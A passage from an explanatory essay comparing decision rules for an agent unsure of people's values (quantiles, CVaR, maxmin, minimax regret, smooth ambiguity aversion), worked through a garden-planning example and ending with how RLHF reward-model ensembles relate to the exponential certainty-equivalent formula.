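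Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, prove a converse. Suppose a rule gives each action a number that depends only on the distribution of its scores. If the equation above holds for every continuous, increasing m, the rule must be a quantile. If the equation must also hold for decreasing functions, the rule must be the median, at least for distributions without gaps. Anyone who wants this kind of independence from the sizes of scores therefore has to accept a quantile rule and its drawbacks.

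The result requires m to apply to all the scores alike. If the planner shrinks only the "bit of everything" column to 40%, the median for the playing fields falls to 4.8 and the median for the paths and benches falls to 6, so the choice changes. An agent using a quantile rule doesn't need to know how much larger one score is than another, but it does need to know whether a score under one hypothesis is higher than a score under another. Chambers (2007), in *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, similarly assumes that utilities are comparable between individuals. He requires society's utility to use the same units and, as a mild condition, to respect improvements for its members. Quantiles are one of the forms he derives for the combined utility.

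Quantiles also exist when there is no finite mean. In the St. Petersburg case, the mean is infinite but the median is 2. Rostek argues that this robustness to extreme values has practical uses, including making polls harder to manipulate.

### The axioms and the caution setting

Rostek derives the rule from five axioms. Under the central axiom, each action has a *pivotal event*, and results outside that event matter only for whether they are better or worse than the result inside it. For a median maximiser judging the playing fields, the pivotal event is that the "bit of everything" hypothesis is true, which gives a score of 12. Replacing the −25 and −5 with any scores of 12 or less, and the 14 and 16 with any scores of 12 or more, would not change how the agent ranks the playing fields against the other actions.

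The remaining axioms require a consistent ranking of actions, at least one strict preference, a form of continuity, and comparisons of likelihood that do not reverse when irrelevant results change. Rostek proves that an agent satisfies all five axioms exactly when it maximises a quantile, and that its choices determine a unique τ. If τ is strictly between 0 and 1, they also determine a unique set of probabilities. So a quantile maximiser can ignore the size of most scores and still have coherent beliefs, but it violates the sure-thing principle.

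*Static and dynamic quantile preferences* (de Castro and Galvao, 2022) gives axioms for single choices and sequences of choices, partly to separate an agent's tastes from its beliefs. In this model, τ alone sets the agent's attitude to risk, which generally takes a whole function to describe in expected utility theory. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) develops the version for choices over time, in which the value of a plan is the utility it gives now plus the discounted τ-quantile of the value of continuing. τ then controls caution, and the shape of the utility function controls only the trade-off between present and future.

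Supporters like τ partly because it is easy to interpret. With τ at 25%, an agent judges each action by a score that it is at least 75% sure of reaching. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the same idea by ranking chatbot responses by a low quantile of their predicted ratings. The meaning of β in the exponential smooth rule depends on the scale of the scores. That rule divides every score by β, so if the scores double, β must also double to keep the same degree of caution, while τ can stay the same.

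Manski gives another interpretation of τ. An agent predicts an action's score with a single number and receives a penalty proportional to the error. If the penalty per point is three times as large for overestimating as for underestimating, the best prediction is the 25% quantile. If the penalties are equal, it is the median. Manski also shows that when one action is more likely than another to score very low and also more likely to score very high, agents with a low τ favour the less spread-out action and agents with a high τ favour the more spread-out one. Rostek concludes that τ ranks all quantile maximisers by their aversion to bad results, regardless of their wealth or the size of the stakes.

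Some people seem to maximise a quantile when they choose for themselves. *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants made 242 choices between pairs of money lotteries, then picked one of six decision rules for a bot to use on their behalf. Three of the rules maximised expected utility and three maximised a quantile. Depending on the measure, the quantile model described 30% to 50% of participants better than expected utility did. The average estimated τ was 0.42, slightly more cautious than the median. This may be a reason for an agent acting for such people to use a quantile, but the participants faced known odds and modest stakes, and they might want a different rule for an agent that is unsure what they value.

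Manski also identifies a weakness in the rule. If one action is better than another at some quantiles and worse at none, the rule never ranks it lower, but may rank the two equally. Suppose improving the paths and benches raised their score under the "garden as it always was" hypothesis from −10 to 5. The 25% quantile would still be 6, so the planner would be indifferent to a 15-point improvement. Manski suggests breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. The planner would then accept the improvement if it lowered no other score, but not if it lowered the 25% quantile at all.

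### Why the median is not a mild form of caution

The median is not a compromise between the worst case and the average, even though it lies between the lowest score and the highest. The choice between the playing fields and the paths and benches shows this. The table below sorts each action's scores from worst to best and adds them up one at a time.

| Number of scores added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
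|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (paths and benches) | −10 | −4 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| B (playing fields) | −25 | −30 | −18 | −4 | 12 |
| C's lead | 15 | 26 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

C is ahead at every step. Economists call this *second-order stochastic dominance*, and it implies that any rule averaging an increasing, concave function φ of the scores ranks C above B.

To see why, let c₁ to c₅ be C's scores in increasing order, let b₁ to b₅ be B's, and let φ′ be the slope of φ. A concave curve never rises above its tangent lines, so

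φ(cₖ) − φ(bₖ) ≥ φ′(cₖ) · (cₖ − bₖ).

Write Lₖ for C's lead after k scores. Adding the five inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

Σ φ(cₖ) − Σ φ(bₖ) ≥ [φ′(c₁) − φ′(c₂)]·L₁ + [φ′(c₂) − φ′(c₃)]·L₂ + [φ′(c₃) − φ′(c₄)]·L₃ + [φ′(c₄) − φ′(c₅)]·L₄ + φ′(c₅)·L₅.

The slope of a concave function never increases as the score rises, so no bracket is negative. The last term is positive because φ is increasing, so the sum is positive.

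The argument applies to the posterior mean, for which φ is a straight line, and to the exponential smooth rule at every value of β, so both prefer the paths and benches (C) to the playing fields. Maxmin does too, because C's worst score is −10 and the playing fields' is −25. The median rule chooses the playing fields because their median score is five points higher, and it does not count their two lowest scores, which are 15 and 11 points lower than C's.

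Rostek accepts this consequence and advises against maximising quantiles when the spread of results is a concern. The case for the median is therefore that it is robust to extreme scores, because it does not depend on their exact size. Someone who mainly wants to avoid serious harm has little reason to choose it.

### Armstrong's median maximiser

Stuart Armstrong proposed the median as an alternative to expected utility in a 2015 blog post, *Median utility rather than mean?*, partly to avoid *Pascal's mugging*. In this version of the fanaticism problem, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomically large reward that will almost certainly never come. The median result of paying is the loss of the money, so a median maximiser refuses. It would pay only if it faced so many independent offers that it would probably gain by accepting them, which Armstrong considers the right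 behaviour.

Armstrong also argues that the median and mean rules usually lead to the same choices for an agent with many decisions to make. The median of a distribution is always within one standard deviation of its mean. As independent gambles add up, the standard deviation of the total tends to shrink relative to the mean, so the two rules lead to increasingly similar choices.

Suppose a gamble has a 40% chance of gaining 7 points and a 60% chance of losing 3. Its mean is +1, but its median is −3, so a median maximiser refuses the gamble if it is offered only once. If it can choose in advance how many of ten independent gambles to accept, it takes nine. The median number of wins is then four, for a net gain of 13 points. A tenth gamble would lower the median total by 3 points, because the median number of wins would still be four. A mean maximiser takes all ten and expects to gain 10 points,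 only one more than the median maximiser's expected gain.

This convergence depends on the gambles being independent, and gambles on one group's values usually aren't. If the planner redesigns ten gardens for the same residents, the same hypothesis is true for all ten. Giving every garden the same treatment multiplies each score by ten, and the median rule still chooses playing fields everywhere. If the planner instead works for ten towns whose values are independent, good and bad results tend to cancel out. The median total for ten festival grounds is then about 150, close to the mean of 160 and far above the median total for any other action repeated ten times. A median maximiser would therefore behave much like a mean maximiser across the ten towns, but not across several gardens in one town.

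Armstrong considers the objection that a median maximiser would never wear a seat belt. Suppose each car journey without a belt carries a one in 100,000 chance of death, and a person will make 40,000 journeys. Never wearing a belt then gives about a 33% chance of death. The median result is survival with or without a belt, so a median maximiser avoids the small nuisance of buckling up.

Armstrong calls this result ridiculous but says it comes from looking at seat belts in isolation. A median maximiser should list complete policies for its whole life, work out the median result of each, and choose once. Such policies also cover crossing the road, smoking and standing near the edges of tall buildings. Without any precautions, the combined chance of death would be well above 50%, so the best policy includes many precautions. He also says the independence axiom does not apply when there is only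 a single choice.

Armstrong acknowledges that the agent still takes only enough precautions to bring the chance of death just below 50%, but he replies that real lives include lesser harms too. If the agent also wants to avoid light injuries, which are much more common than deaths, it has to keep the chance of any injury below 50%, and that should make deaths rare.

This reply assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm. A median maximiser is indifferent between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of a light injury if the other 51% of results are the same. Similarly, losing a house usually puts a person in the worse half of possible lives with or without an insurance payout, so the payout doesn't raise the median and the premium lowers it. Considering whole policies rather than single actions helps when many separate risks combine to affect the median, but it gives the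 agent no reason to make a bad result less bad.

In the garden example, the hypotheses under which the playing fields score −25 and −5 have a combined probability of 40%. If the −25 were −25,000 because the work would destroy something the residents could never replace, the median rule would still choose the playing fields.

### Averaging the worst cases

CVaR keeps the focus on bad results but takes account of how bad they are. Banks have long measured risk with a low quantile of their profits, which they call value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, propose replacing it with CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. For scores rather than losses, it can be written as

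CVaR_α(a) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_p(a) dp.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the quantiles from 0 up to α. At 25%, the quantile rule gives the paths and benches a score of 6, while CVaR gives them −6.8 because it includes the possible score of −10. If that −10 became −1,000, the quantile would still be 6, but CVaR would fall to −798.8.

Over the worst 40% of the posterior, the festival ground averages −20, the playing fields −15, the paths and benches −2 and the mended gate 1, so the planner mends the gate, as it does at every α below 60%. Between 60% and about 87% it chooses the paths and benches, and above that the festival ground. It never chooses the playing fields, because the paths and benches lead them in the running totals and so have a higher CVaR at every level. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show more generally, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk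 Models*, that several models built on quantiles and tail averages are consistent with second-order stochastic dominance.

CVaR also favours spreading risks. Suppose the town can fund either of two projects or half of each, and that half a project earns half the score. Each project scores −20 under one of the five hypotheses, a different one for each project, and 4 under the other four. Either project alone has a 25% quantile of 4. Half of each scores −8 under two hypotheses and 4 under the other three, so its 25% quantile is −8 and the quantile rule chooses a single project. At the same level, CVaR is −15.2 for one project and −8 for half of each, so it ranks the mixture higher. Acerbi and Tasche regard this property as essential to any measure of risk.

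Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced a way to choose investments using CVaR. Fadina and colleagues report that recent international banking rules, the Basel Accords, proposed replacing value at risk with CVaR. Banks still widely use value at risk.

The drawback of switching to CVaR is that the sizes of the scores matter again. Suppose an increasing function turns −30, −25, −10 and −5 into −5, −4, −2 and −1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. At 40%, the CVaR of the paths and benches rises from −2 to 2, and they replace the mended gate as the best action, whereas the best action under any quantile rule would stay the same.

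Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) treat all these rules as weighted averages of quantiles in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Putting all the weight on one quantile gives a quantile rule, spreading it evenly from 0 to α gives CVaR, and spreading it evenly over every quantile gives the mean. Other weightings can combine CVaR with the mean. The paper proves a limit on how far a system that learns by trial and error falls short of the best policy while learning. For CVaR, this limit grows in proportion to 1/α, so reducing α from 40% to 1% makes it 40 times larger. A small α makes CVaR depend on rare, extreme cases, which an agent has the least data about.

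## The case for guarding against the worst case

As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR comes to depend only on the lowest score, which is what the maxmin rule uses. In the garden, every action except mending the gate has a negative lowest score, so the planner mends the gate. It can then promise the residents a gain of one point whichever of the five accounts is true. This promise doesn't depend on the planner's probabilities, which come from a model of human choice that may be wrong.

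### From Wald's statistics to sets of probabilities

The rule entered statistics through Abraham Wald, who built a general theory of decisions from data between 1939 and his death in 1950. In this theory, as Manski (2019) describes it in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, the statistician picks a function before any data arrive that assigns an action to every possible sample. Each function has an average result over repeated samples in each state of the world, and the statistician has to compare functions that do well in different states. A statistician with a prior over the states can average across them, but Wald suggested that one without a prior judge each function by its average result in its worst state. He compared the problem to a game against nature and thought it reasonable, when the state is unknown, to act as if nature were trying to make the statistician lose.

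Wald recommended guarding against the worst case only when a prior does not exist or is unknown. The garden planner has a posterior, so Wald's argument applies only if the planner has reason to distrust that posterior.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, deal with agents that have some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one set of numbers. An act f gives a result f(s) in each state s, and its value is

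J(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Here u is a single utility function and C is a set of probability distributions over the states. The agent calculates the expected utility of f under every distribution in C and takes the lowest value.

Their example uses two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 black and 50 red, and the second holds black and red in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. As with Ellsberg's bets, people tend to prefer the urn with known odds. Suppose utility equals dollars and C allows any probability of black in the second urn from 30% to 70%. A bet on the first urn is then worth 50. A bet on black in the second urn is worth 30, and so is a bet on red, because each bet is valued at the distribution in C that is worst for it.

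### Two axioms about mixtures

Under *uncertainty aversion*, if an agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them, such as tossing a coin to choose one, must be at least as good as either. The bets on black and red in the second urn are worth 30 each. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the two bets hedge each other, so the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, and the mixture is worth 50. The independence axiom would make the mixture worth only 30.

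*Certainty independence* keeps part of that axiom. Under it, mixing two acts with the same *constant* act, one that gives the same result in every state, never changes how they rank. A bet on black is worth $50 with the first urn and $30 with the second. Mixing each equally with a sure $40 gives $45 and $35, which preserves the order because a sure payment can't offset the uncertainty in either bet. Mixing each equally with a bet on red in the second urn gives $40 and $50, which reverses the order. The bet on red cancels the uncertainty about black in the second urn but adds uncertainty to the bet on the first. The full axiom forbids this reversal, but certainty independence allows it because the bet on red isn't a constant act.

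Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) prove that an agent satisfies these two axioms and some standard ones exactly when it ranks acts by J for some set C. The agent's choices determine C uniquely unless it is indifferent between all acts. If the agent also satisfies the full independence axiom, C contains a single distribution and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

Together the two axioms lead to a very pessimistic rule, even though neither mentions a worst case. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, discuss the complaint that the rule is almost paranoid. They reply that C describes the agent's choices and need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. An agent with a small C may have good evidence, or it may have little evidence and not much mind the uncertainty. The rule becomes extreme when C includes every distribution that the evidence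 has not ruled out.

### When the set contains value hypotheses

The agent in this theory knows what it wants but is unsure of the probabilities. A planner that is unsure what people want can apply the theory in two ways, which give different results.

The milder way is to treat the five value hypotheses as the states and let C be a set of posteriors. Suppose the planner treats its 20% figure as rough and allows each hypothesis any probability from 10% to 30%. For each action, the least favourable posterior puts 30% on each of the two lowest scores, 20% on the middle one and 10% on each of the two highest. The lowest expected scores are then 1.9 for the paths and benches, 1 for the gate, 0.5 for the festival ground and −3.6 for the playing fields, so the planner adds the paths and benches.

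The other way is to put the value hypotheses themselves in the set. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives the conditions under which an agent ranks lotteries by

min over u in U of Eₚ[u],

where p is a lottery and U is a set of utility functions. He describes a conservative person who is unclear how to evaluate the outcomes, considers many evaluations and acts on the worst. This is the version that mends the gate. It amounts to letting C contain every possible posterior over the five hypotheses, including those that are certain of one of them.

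The planner's probabilities then have no effect. Even if a thousand answers in favour of sport reduced the probability of "garden as it always was" to one in a million, the four minimum scores would be the same and the planner would still only mend the gate. A hypothesis drops out only when its probability is exactly zero, which never happens under the exponential model of human choice because the model gives every choice some chance under every hypothesis. In practice someone has to remove the improbable hypotheses first, for example all those below 1%, and the result can depend heavily on the cutoff.

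Applying maxmin to uncertainty about values rather than probabilities also creates a measurement problem. Scores from a single utility function share a scale, but when each hypothesis has its own utility function, the minimum depends on where the zero is set for each one. For example, adding 40 points to every score in the "garden as it always was" column leaves that hypothesis's ranking of the actions unchanged, but it raises the lowest score of the paths and benches from −10 to 6, so they replace the gate as the maxmin choice.

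### Valuing each prospect in money

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid this problem by converting prospects into money before taking the minimum. Suppose an agent has a set W of candidate utility functions for money. For each function v, let c(p, v) be the certainty equivalent of the lottery p in money. The value of the lottery is the lowest of these sums:

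V(p) = min over v in W of c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(Eₚ[v]).

In one of their examples, a person is offered a gamble with an even chance of $0 or $10,000. Any value from $3,500 to $4,500 seems plausible to her, so she will pay at most $3,500. Doubling one of the candidate utility functions or adding a constant to it changes none of these figures. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every candidate, so caution lowers only the value of risky prospects. Under Maccheroni's rule, a sure sum can also have several values, and the agent uses the lowest.

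This difference helps explain an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Of 95 people, 80% chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so expected utility requires the same choice in both.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with just two utility functions. The first values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. In the second pair, the other function gives the lower values, which are 535 for the 20% chance of 4,000 and 530 for the 25% chance of 3,000. Caution therefore counts against the gamble when the alternative is certain, but not when both options are risky.

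More money is better under every candidate in this model, and the candidates differ only in how much risk is worth taking, whereas the garden hypotheses differ in what counts as good. The planner could still work out what payment to the town would be exactly as good as the playing fields under each hypothesis, and then use the lowest figure. This method requires money to have some value under every hypothesis, and it makes money the common scale.

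### Unanimity and its cautious completion

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives maxmin from a different starting point, which suits an agent that has to answer to other people. It calls a choice *objectively rational* if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Preferring f to g is objectively rational in this model when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set.

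This unanimity test often can't rank the actions. If the garden planner applies it to the five hypotheses, it can't rank any of the six pairs of actions, because each action beats each of the others under at least one hypothesis. The planner still has to act, so it also needs a complete ranking.

Gilboa and colleagues link the two rankings with two conditions. *Consistency* requires the complete ranking to keep every comparison that passes the unanimity test. *Caution* requires the agent to rank a constant act at least as high as an uncertain one unless the uncertain act is unanimously at least as good. Given their other axioms, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when the complete ranking is maxmin over the same set.

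The paths and benches, for example, have a lowest score of −10, so they are unanimously at least as good as a sure −10, and Consistency requires the rule to keep that comparison. They are not unanimously at least as good as any sure score above −10, so Caution requires the rule to rank every such score at least as high as them. Only a value of −10 meets both conditions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a similar result for lotteries over money, where the principle is "when in doubt, go with certainty".

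Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is much more demanding than Consistency. The posterior mean also satisfies Consistency, since an action that scores at least as high as another under every hypothesis has at least as high an average. Replacing Caution with the independence axiom gives a complete ranking based on a single distribution from the set. Consistency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer maxmin to the mean. The case for maxmin also requires the claim that an agent should not gamble with other people's interests unless it could justify the gamble to them whatever they turn out to value. This claim is more plausible for a trustee who might destroy something irreplaceable than for a planner choosing where to put benches.

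### Leaving the ranking incomplete

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that an agent could accept an incomplete ranking. Gilboa and Marinacci describe one way to act on such a ranking, which is to keep the status quo until some alternative is better under every hypothesis. In the garden, mending the gate is the only action that is better than doing nothing under all five hypotheses, so an agent following this rule also mends the gate.

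The two rules differ if the town already has the paths and benches. Suppose the planner can keep them or restore the old garden with a mended gate, at no cost. Under maxmin, the planner removes them, because their lowest score is −10 and the restored garden's is 1. Under the status quo rule, the planner keeps them, because they score higher than the garden under four of the five hypotheses. Gilboa and Marinacci find that the status quo rule describes organisations' behaviour reasonably well, but report that many people consider it less than rational. The rule also produces a gap between the prices at which an agent will buy and sell. Agents that reason with sets of probabilities may also reverse their plans as evidence arrives.

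An agent with an incomplete ranking can also ask for help when it can't rank the options. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't recognise when this happens, because their designers build them to optimise. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equal. The test is to improve one option slightly. If the residents considered the playing fields and the benches exactly equal, one extra bench would make them prefer the benches. If they still had no preference, the options would be incommensurable.

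An agent that gives each option a single number can't represent this result, because two numbers are either equal or different. Listing every option that no other option beats on all objectives doesn't help either, because the list can include equal options, incommensurable options and options that people clearly prefer to others on the list. Wang also argues that referring hard choices to a human is not enough in many settings. A driverless car, for example, has to choose a new trajectory at every time step.

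Benavoli and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers collect data. People who compare language model answers usually have to pick one and cannot report that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI assistants need to be able to represent incomplete preferences.

Asking the residents works well when they know what they want and the planner doesn't. If the residents themselves can't rank the playing fields and the benches, the planner still needs a rule such as maxmin or keeping the default.

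### Minimax regret

A maxmin planner may have no use for the answers anyway. No action scores more than 1 under the "garden as it always was" hypothesis, so no plan can have a worst case above 1, however much the planner learns before acting. The planner would not give up even 0.01 points for a complete and truthful account of what the residents value. Savage made this kind of objection to Wald's rule in the 1950s and recommended measuring losses differently.

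The *regret* of an action under a hypothesis is the difference between its score and the best score that any available action has under that hypothesis. The minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

minₐ maxᵢ [ max_b sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(a) ].

Manski describes the result as the choice that is uniformly nearest to optimal. To calculate it for the garden, each column must stand for the same hypothesis for every action. The best scores in the five columns are 1, 6, 12, 15 and 100, which gives these regrets:

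| Action | Garden as it always was | Quiet | A bit of everything | Sport and play | Festivals above all | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (festival ground) | 31 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| B (playing fields) | 26 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 84 | 84 |
| C (paths and benches) | 11 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 91 | 91 |
| D (mended gate) | 0 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 99 | 99 |

Under the regret rule, the planner builds the festival ground, and the gate, which maxmin ranked first, comes last. Both rules judge an action by its worst case, but maxmin measures outcomes from a fixed zero, while regret measures them from the best the planner could have done. Under maxmin, the worst case for the three ambitious actions is that the residents love the old garden, and the gate is the best action in that case. Under regret, missing a gain of 99 points is as bad as causing an avoidable loss of 99, so the worst case for every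 action except the festival ground is that the residents want festivals.

Evidence does have value under the regret rule. If the planner could learn exactly what the residents value before acting, its only regret would be the points it gave up to find out, so it would give up as many as 31. The rule also doesn't need a zero point for each hypothesis, because adding 40 to every entry in a column leaves the differences within that column unchanged.

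However, minimax regret offers little protection against harm. The planner chooses the festival ground because of the same score of 100 that decided the choice under the posterior mean. If that score were 30, the largest regrets would be 31, 26, 21 and 29, and the planner would choose the paths and benches. With the score at 100, the planner would build the festival ground under minimax regret if the festival hypothesis had any probability above zero, whereas the posterior-mean rule requires a probability of about 8%.

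An action's regret also depends on which other actions are available. With the festival ground on offer, the playing fields have the lowest maximum regret of the other three actions. If the council rules out the festival ground, the maximum regrets become 11 for the paths and benches, 15 for the gate and 26 for the playing fields. The playing fields drop from first of the three to last, although nobody's values have changed. Savage thought such a reversal was acceptable for a group whose members disagree, because a new option can reasonably change their compromise. It is harder to defend for an agent trying to work out what one person wants.

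## The case for a smooth criterion between average and worst case

Maxmin and minimax regret each rank an action by a single entry in its row, without using the planner's probabilities. The smooth ambiguity rule uses every score and every probability, but gives low scores extra weight. The garden planner builds the festival ground, adds the paths and benches, or only mends the gate, depending on the caution parameter β.

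### Averaging twice

Klibanoff and colleagues designed the rule for a person who knows what she wants but is unsure which probabilities apply. Let π be one candidate set of probabilities for the states of the world, and let μ(π) be her confidence that π is correct. The value of an act f is

V(f) = Σ_π μ(π) · φ( Σₛ π(s) u(f(s)) ).

The inner sum is the expected utility of f if π is correct. The outer sum averages these expected utilities after φ transforms them. If φ is a straight line, the two averages reduce to a single average and she maximises ordinary expected utility.

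The formula follows from three assumptions. First, the decision maker maximises expected utility when she knows the odds, which gives the utility function u. Second, she also maximises expected utility when she bets on which π is correct, but with a utility function v that may be more cautious. Third, she values any act as she would a bet on which π is correct that pays, for each π, the sure amount she would accept in place of the act if she knew that π was correct. The function φ then converts u into v. Suppose she values a fair coin toss between $0 and $100 at $50. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether an investment is worth $0 or $100, she might value it at only $40. Her φ is then concave, because she is more cautious when betting on which expert is right than when betting on a coin.

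Klibanoff and colleagues think the model's main advantage over maxmin is that it separates belief from attitude. When the garden planner let each hypothesis have any probability from 10% to 30%, the width of that range could have reflected thin evidence or a timid planner. Maxmin can't vary one while holding the other fixed. In the smooth model, μ represents the evidence and φ represents the planner's attitude to it.

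Maxmin also ignores everything between the extremes. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, one act has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under four candidate probability distributions, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin and any weighted average of the best and worst cases rank the two acts equally. If the four candidates are equally likely, both acts average 2.5, but the smooth rule ranks the first higher because its expected utilities vary less.

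### From rival probabilities to rival values

The model can be applied to values by replacing each π with a value hypothesis and each expected utility with a score. This gives Σᵢ pᵢ φ(sᵢ(a)), the formula in the first table of rules. But the assumptions behind it become harder to accept. The second assumption concerns bets on what the residents value, and it may be impossible to settle such bets. The third used a single utility function to compare results across the candidates, but the planner has a different one for each hypothesis.

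A related model covers uncertainty about utilities directly. Nau (2001), in *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities*, describes a person who may be unsure of her own probabilities and utilities and dislikes that uncertainty. Her preferences have the form

U(w) = Σᵢ uᵢ( Σⱼ vᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ) ),

where i stands for the uncertain matter, j for a chance event with known odds, and wᵢⱼ for the money she receives if both occur. The inner function v can change with i, so the same money can be worth different amounts in different cases, much as the same playing fields are worth different amounts under different hypotheses. This generality has a cost. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that Nau does not try to separate beliefs from utilities uniquely. If a person gives great weight to one case, her choices may not reveal whether she thinks it likely or thinks that more is at stake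 in it.

### The exponential formula

With φ(x) = −exp(−x/β), setting φ(c) equal to the average of φ over an action's scores gives its certainty equivalent c:

−exp(−c/β) = −Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β), so c = −β ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β).

In the garden, this gives:

| β | A (festival ground) | B (playing fields) | C (paths and benches) | D (mended gate) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1 | A |
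| 20 | −7.8 | −4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | C |
| 10 | −15.5 | −10.7 | 0.8 | 1 | D |

The planner switches from the festival ground to the paths and benches when β falls to about 60, and to the gate when it falls to about 10.6.

When β is large, exp(−s/β) is close to 1 − s/β, so the certainty equivalent is close to the mean. When β is small, the term for the lowest score outweighs the rest. If that score is m and its hypothesis has probability p, the certainty equivalent lies between m and m + β ln(1/p), so it approaches m as β approaches zero. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that, from any starting φ, there is a sequence of increasingly ambiguity-averse functions whose rankings of acts approach those of maxmin over the hypotheses with positive probability.

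The strongest argument for the exponential rule is that it limits the effect of suspiciously high scores while remaining sensitive to harm. Suppose β is 20 and an error raises the festival ground's best score from 100 to a million. The certainty equivalent rises by only about 0.02 points, while the mean rises to about 200,000. If the worst score falls from −30 to −60 instead, the certainty equivalent drops from −7.8 to −30.5. Neither change would affect the median.

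The exponential form also removes the arbitrary choice of where to set a zero point shared by all the hypotheses. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only a straight-line or exponential φ keeps the ranking of acts unchanged whenever the same amount is added to every score. A logarithm ranks a sure 0.18 above an even chance of 0.1 or 0.3, but reverses this ranking after 50 is added to every score. An agent using a logarithm would therefore need a meaningful zero point even if all the hypotheses shared one.

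People's ambiguity aversion does not seem to be constant. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido rejected constant aversion and found substantial evidence that aversion decreases as people become better off. Ozbek points out that such a change could come from people's attitudes, the probabilities they assign, or both. The finding counts against the exponential as a description of people, but less against using it in an agent whose zero point is only a convention, unless the people the agent serves want it to take more risks when they are doing well.

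### An adversary who pays to distort the posterior

The same formula has another derivation, which doesn't mention φ. Suppose an adversary can replace the planner's posterior p with another distribution q, but must pay for the change. The price is β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

a measure of how far q is from p that is zero only when the two are equal. The adversary wants to make the action look as bad as possible at the lowest price, so the action's value is

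min over q of [ Σᵢ qᵢ sᵢ + β · KL(q‖p) ].

To solve this, let Z = Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β) and let q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives sᵢ = −β ln(q*ᵢ/pᵢ) − β ln Z. Substituting this for sᵢ turns the expression in brackets into

−β ln Z + β · KL(q‖q*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero when q = q*. The minimum is therefore −β ln Z, which is the certainty equivalent.

At β = 20, the adversary responds to the festival ground by raising the probability of "garden as it always was" from 20% to 61% and cutting that of the festival hypothesis to about 0.1%. This lowers the average score from 16 to −18.9, and adding the adversary's penalty of 11.0 for the distortion gives a total of −7.8. For the paths and benches, the adversary raises the garden hypothesis only to 37%, because they score −10 under it rather than −30, and a larger distortion would increase the penalty by more than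 it lowered the average score.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this method into economics from control theory, where engineers design controllers that still work if their model of a machine is slightly wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a decision maker who has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. She considers other distributions too, but the further one is from all her models, the less it counts. If she trusts that one of her models is correct, the criterion reduces to maxmin over those models.

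Improbable hypotheses matter less than they do under maxmin because the adversary is penalized for shifting probability toward them. Suppose evidence reduces the probability of "garden as it always was" to one in a million and leaves the other four hypotheses equally likely. A maxmin planner still only mends the gate. At β = 10, the smooth rule values the paths and benches at 7.4 and chooses them. The penalty for putting all the probability on the garden hypothesis would now be 10 × ln(1,000,000), or about 138 points, so that hypothesis could dominate only if its scores were extremely low.

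However, the adversary cannot add a hypothesis that the planner has left out, because the divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to a hypothesis that p rules out. The rule therefore protects against wrong probabilities, but not against missing hypotheses or errors in the values that a hypothesis assigns to actions.

### Combining several reward models

Developers who train language models on human ratings face a version of the garden problem. One precaution against overoptimisation is to train several reward models and combine their ratings. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three existing ways of combining them are special cases or approximations of the exponential formula, with each reward model as one equally likely hypothesis:

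| Combined rating | Relation to −β ln E[exp(−r/β)] |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | The limit as β grows |
| Lowest rating | The limit as β approaches zero |
| Average minus a multiple λ of the variance | Exact for a normal distribution, with λ = 1/(2β) |

The third rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

c = mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

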